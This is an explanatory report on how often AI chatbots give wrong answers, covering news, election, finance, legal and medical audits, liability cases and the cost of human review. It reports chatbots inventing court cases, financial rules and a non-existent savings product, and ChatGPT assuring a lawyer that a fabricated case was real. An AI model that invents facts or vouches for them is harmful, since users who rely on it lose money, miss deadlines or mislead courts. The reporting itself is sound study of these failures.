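Some errors appear to come from outdated facts stored in the weights. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death, so the model had probably combined a stored fact with a newer one from a web page.

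The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since the EBU complains in the same report that AI assistants draw readers away from publishers. That might have made them stricter about sourcing, but it can't explain factual errors such as an assistant naming the wrong pope.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of replies with any significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but this difference could be due to chance, since there were only 362 replies in the first round and 237 in the second.

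The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra ones individual broadcasters added. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found the same trend in its own tests. Chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts that drew a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

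Fewer refusals explain part of that rise. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, so about 26% of their answers were false (18 out of 69). If they had answered every prompt in 2025 at that error rate, the figure would have reached 26%. The other nine points must have another cause, perhaps harder questions among those the chatbots used to decline, or unreliable pages that their search tools found.

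### Answers that change from day to day

A single test can miss errors that a chatbot makes only some of the time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the replies to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

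Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented outdated figures as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time.

When a chatbot answers the same question differently on another day, the cause is usually the random choice of words or different search results, unless the developer has replaced the model. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the next user will get one. If a chatbot is wrong about something one day in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and one who asks on ten separate days still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

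Publishing a correction doesn't reliably help either. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it published fact checks of them.

### Election rules in ten states

Election rules suit such an audit because they vary by state and change between elections. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, collected 2,400 answers in June that year. They asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish, with search switched on. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary, such as whether someone can vote by mail, and five contained a disputed or misleading claim.

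The researchers used official sources to write full answers to the ordinary questions. A language model then flagged possible errors in the replies, and seven analysts made the final judgements. In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its replies accurate and complete, compared with about 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete replies fell to 55%, mostly because replies left out details.

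De la Fuente and colleagues treat only the 12% of replies graded outdated or inaccurate as seriously misleading. That figure may be too low, because their grading rules define an incomplete reply as one that could lead a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

After a small change in the law, nearly every model can give an outdated answer, as happened with Arizona's rule on mail ballots. Voters whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file used to have five business days after the election to fix it, but for the 2026 elections they have five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit at least once. The fifth calendar day after the election of 3 November was a Sunday and the fifth business day was the following Tuesday, so a voter who relied on the old rule could have been two days late.

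Replies about Utah's mail-voting rules showed a problem similar to the recall failures in closed-book tests. The state asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. Of 12 replies to questions about this number, 10 explained the signature check, compared with only four of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail. The models could evidently obtain the information, from their weights or from a page, but often left it out unless someone asked for it.

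Replies without citations were much worse, and only a third of them were complete. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the models had written these replies without searching. If so, the gap fits the experiments in which search made up for missing knowledge. However, the models chose when to search, so the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty.

The researchers picked the ten states partly for recent changes in the law, so the states are not typical. They also tested five of the models through programming interfaces rather than the apps that voters use, and asked each question only once.

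A later audit's result was close to the 12%. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR reported that 13.9% of answers from seven chatbots in October were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports far higher figures, published in May by the company Forum AI, which found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections and failed 90% of them for accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The two audits used different questions and different definitions of failure, and a reader who sees only "90%" can't tell which definition it reflects.

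Chatbots' error rates should also be compared with those of the sources people would otherwise use. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

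*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the AI Security Institute, reports that around one in eight British voters consulted a chatbot at the 2024 election, and found little evidence that this left people less informed. The underlying paper states its main result in its title, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). A chatbot can make errors and still leave its users better informed on average, although an error could still cause someone to miss a deadline.

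### The 57% failure rate in finance

In September 2026, newspapers reported that chatbots get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn put 121 questions on topics such as pensions, tax and debt to 18 models, five times each. It does not state in its public summary whether the models could search the web.

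Under the strict grading described in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), a reply passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Only 54% of replies passed on easy questions that needed no calculation, and 12% passed on hard ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

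Two categories of incomplete answer made up 55.5% of failures (about 32% of all replies). Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all replies), and out-of-date guidance made up 2.3% (1.3% of all replies).

When a model invents a rule, the user can lose money. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report on *Financial Times* coverage, describes a model that told borrowers they could stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension rule, an error that could have cost the user £17,500 in tax.

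The table compares the three audits. The narrower rates are closer to what most people mean by a wrong answer, although Saturn's rate leaves out errors such as faulty calculations.

| Audit | Replies | Search | Broad failure rate | Narrower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, news, 2025 | 2,709 | Yes | 45% with any significant problem | 20% with significant accuracy problems |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, ordinary questions in English, 2026 | 900 | Yes | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% outdated or inaccurate |
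| Saturn, finance, 2026 | Over 10,000 | Not stated | 57% missing or misstating something required | About 5% with invented or outdated rules |

Saturn's customers compete with free chatbots, so Saturn has an interest in reporting low scores for them. The consumer group Which? has no such interest and also found low scores, from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that doesn't exist, and Copilot quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

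General advice seems to be much better than advice about specific rules. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports research in which models sensibly encouraged people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they aged, though they adjusted poorly to shocks such as unemployment. Models may learn general advice more reliably because thousands of documents recommend diversifying and that advice hardly changes, whereas a tax threshold can change every April.

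### Invented cases in court

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to Avianca's argument that Mata had sued too late, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed it in March 2023. The reply cited several decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. ChatGPT could not search at the time, so it had produced the case names, judges and quotations from its weights.

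Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the cases. Schwartz couldn't find *Varghese* either, but assumed it was unpublished or missing from the firm's database. He asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that it was. When Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, they submitted text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

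Such filings were rare in 2023. By December 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 700 court decisions worldwide that dealt with AI-invented material, and the total has continued to rise. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer.

Courts have responded mainly by enforcing the existing duty to check. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered a claim for about £90 million against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on the client's research. The court warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk contempt proceedings and, at worst, referral to the police. That September, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications.

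That last detail suggests that the database misses many cases. It also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

### What patients get from a model that knows the answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared models' medical knowledge with what people obtained from them. They gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios about someone with symptoms and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever method they normally would, usually a search engine.

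When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and choosing the right action less than 44.2% of the time.

The transcripts suggest that information got lost in both directions. Users often left out important symptoms. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but mixed it with others, and users didn't know which to pick. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

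The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill themselves. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. Still, the 60-point gap between model and user is a strong reason not to use a closed-book score to predict how well a chatbot will serve patients.

### Who or what caused the error

None of these studies measures the error rate of chatbots in general. Auditors choose the questions, often because they are difficult or their answers have recently changed, and only the developers can see what people ask. Press coverage adds to the bias because it rarely reports routine correct answers, such as a library's opening hours.

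Most audits also can't identify what caused an error. A chatbot that names the wrong pope may not have searched, may have found an outdated page, or may have failed to use a current one. Citations sometimes help identify the cause. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary of the news study by Suzgun and colleagues, notes that nine of the ten most-cited websites were primarily in English, although five of the six regional services tested publish in other languages. This suggests that the search was a source of errors. Users also cause errors by leaving out a symptom or pressing a model until it abandons a correct answer.

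To separate the causes of these errors, a researcher would have to ask the same question with search off, then with search on and every retrieved page recorded, and then have real users ask it in their own words. The medical trial did something close to the last step, and performance fell most there.

### Matching the use to the risk

Before deploying a model, it is most useful to know what kinds of facts its users will ask for. Models store common facts better than rare ones, and the audits also found errors on facts that change, even when they are well documented. A museum could reasonably let a model answer questions about Impressionism from its weights, but not about next week's opening hours.

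For changeable facts, a developer can require a search before every answer instead of leaving the choice to the model. In the election audit, replies without citations were weak, which supports requiring a search but doesn't prove that it helps. Search won't help if the official page is out of date, so the operator also has to maintain the service's sources. The model must also be able to decline. NewsGuard's figures suggest that wrong answers can become more common when refusals disappear, and the measure to watch is the share of wrong answers among those given.

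A larger model isn't always necessary. The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on questions about British public services and found that small and large ones could both do the job, but all were inconsistent and occasionally gave very poor answers. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the results also drew attention to people's tendency to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of an error or trust the system over their own judgement.

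Readers' ability to check an answer therefore matters as much as being told to check it. A link to the official page makes checking easy, yet the States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. In a Which? survey, *Can you trust AI?*, about half of AI users said they trusted the answers to a great or reasonable extent, and one in five always or often relied on AI for medical advice. Such advice can be hard to check, since a patient with a headache, for example, has no quick way to test whether it is safe to lie down.

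### Who pays for a wrong answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page on its site explained, and it refused Moffatt a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, as though the chatbot were a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't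 bind other courts, and the software may not have been a language model, but the reasoning applies to any program that answers customers on a company's behalf.

Courts can rule differently on liability when the reader doesn't rely on the answer. In 2023, a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that it was untrue and never published it. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the product carried a warning that it could be wrong.

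Several duties of accuracy already apply, regardless of what tool produced the text. US lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing, which is the rule Castel enforced. US brokers may not send customers false or misleading statements, and *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that their regulator, FINRA, now expects human review of AI output that customers see. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors.

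That last duty is hard to meet when facts are held in weights. In 2025, the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, murdered two of his sons. OpenAI can block the output or let the model search for his name, but there is no database row to correct, and the editing experiments show that changing one fact does not reliably update related ones. The accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

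### How many errors a review leaves

Suppose a company's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 4% are wrong. Staff review every answer before it goes out and catch 80% of the errors.

errors left = answers × error rate × (1 − share caught) = 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 80

Every day, the review removes 320 of the 400 errors, but 80 still reach customers, or about 29,000 a year. If each answer takes two minutes to review, the work takes 333 hours a day and requires about 42 full-time staff.

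The company could review only the riskiest fifth of the answers, which is a fifth of the work of a full review. If these answers contain 70% of the errors, staff will catch 224 errors and 176 will remain. The company could instead set the model to decline questions when its confidence is lowest. If declining one question in ten removes half of the errors, a full review of the remaining answers leaves 40 errors, but 1,000 customers a day get no answer.

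The 80% figure is optimistic if reviewers work from memory. They will spot an absurd claim more easily than a wrong digit, so the errors they miss will tend to be plausible ones. The cost of those errors depends on the subject. At £5 each to correct, 80 errors cost £400 a day. If each cost as much as the pension mistake in Saturn's test, the same 80 errors would cost £1.4 million.

### When checking is cheap

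The same error rate can be harmless where users can check each answer quickly. Suppose a lawyer takes 20 minutes to find a relevant case by hand. A model suggests one in a minute, and the lawyer needs two more minutes to open it in a legal database and confirm that it supports the point. If 10% of suggestions are wrong and the lawyer then searches by hand, the average time is 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5 minutes. The model would save time on average as long as fewer than 85% of its suggestions were wrong.

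A model is a waste of time, even at a low error rate, if the only way to check its answers is to repeat the research. Drafting a household budget, finding the name of a half-remembered film and suggesting search terms avoid this problem because the user can recognise a bad answer. So does looking up a tax deadline, if the model links to the tax authority's page and the user reads it. The user also has to accept the result of the check, which Schwartz did not do when he looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and cited it anyway.
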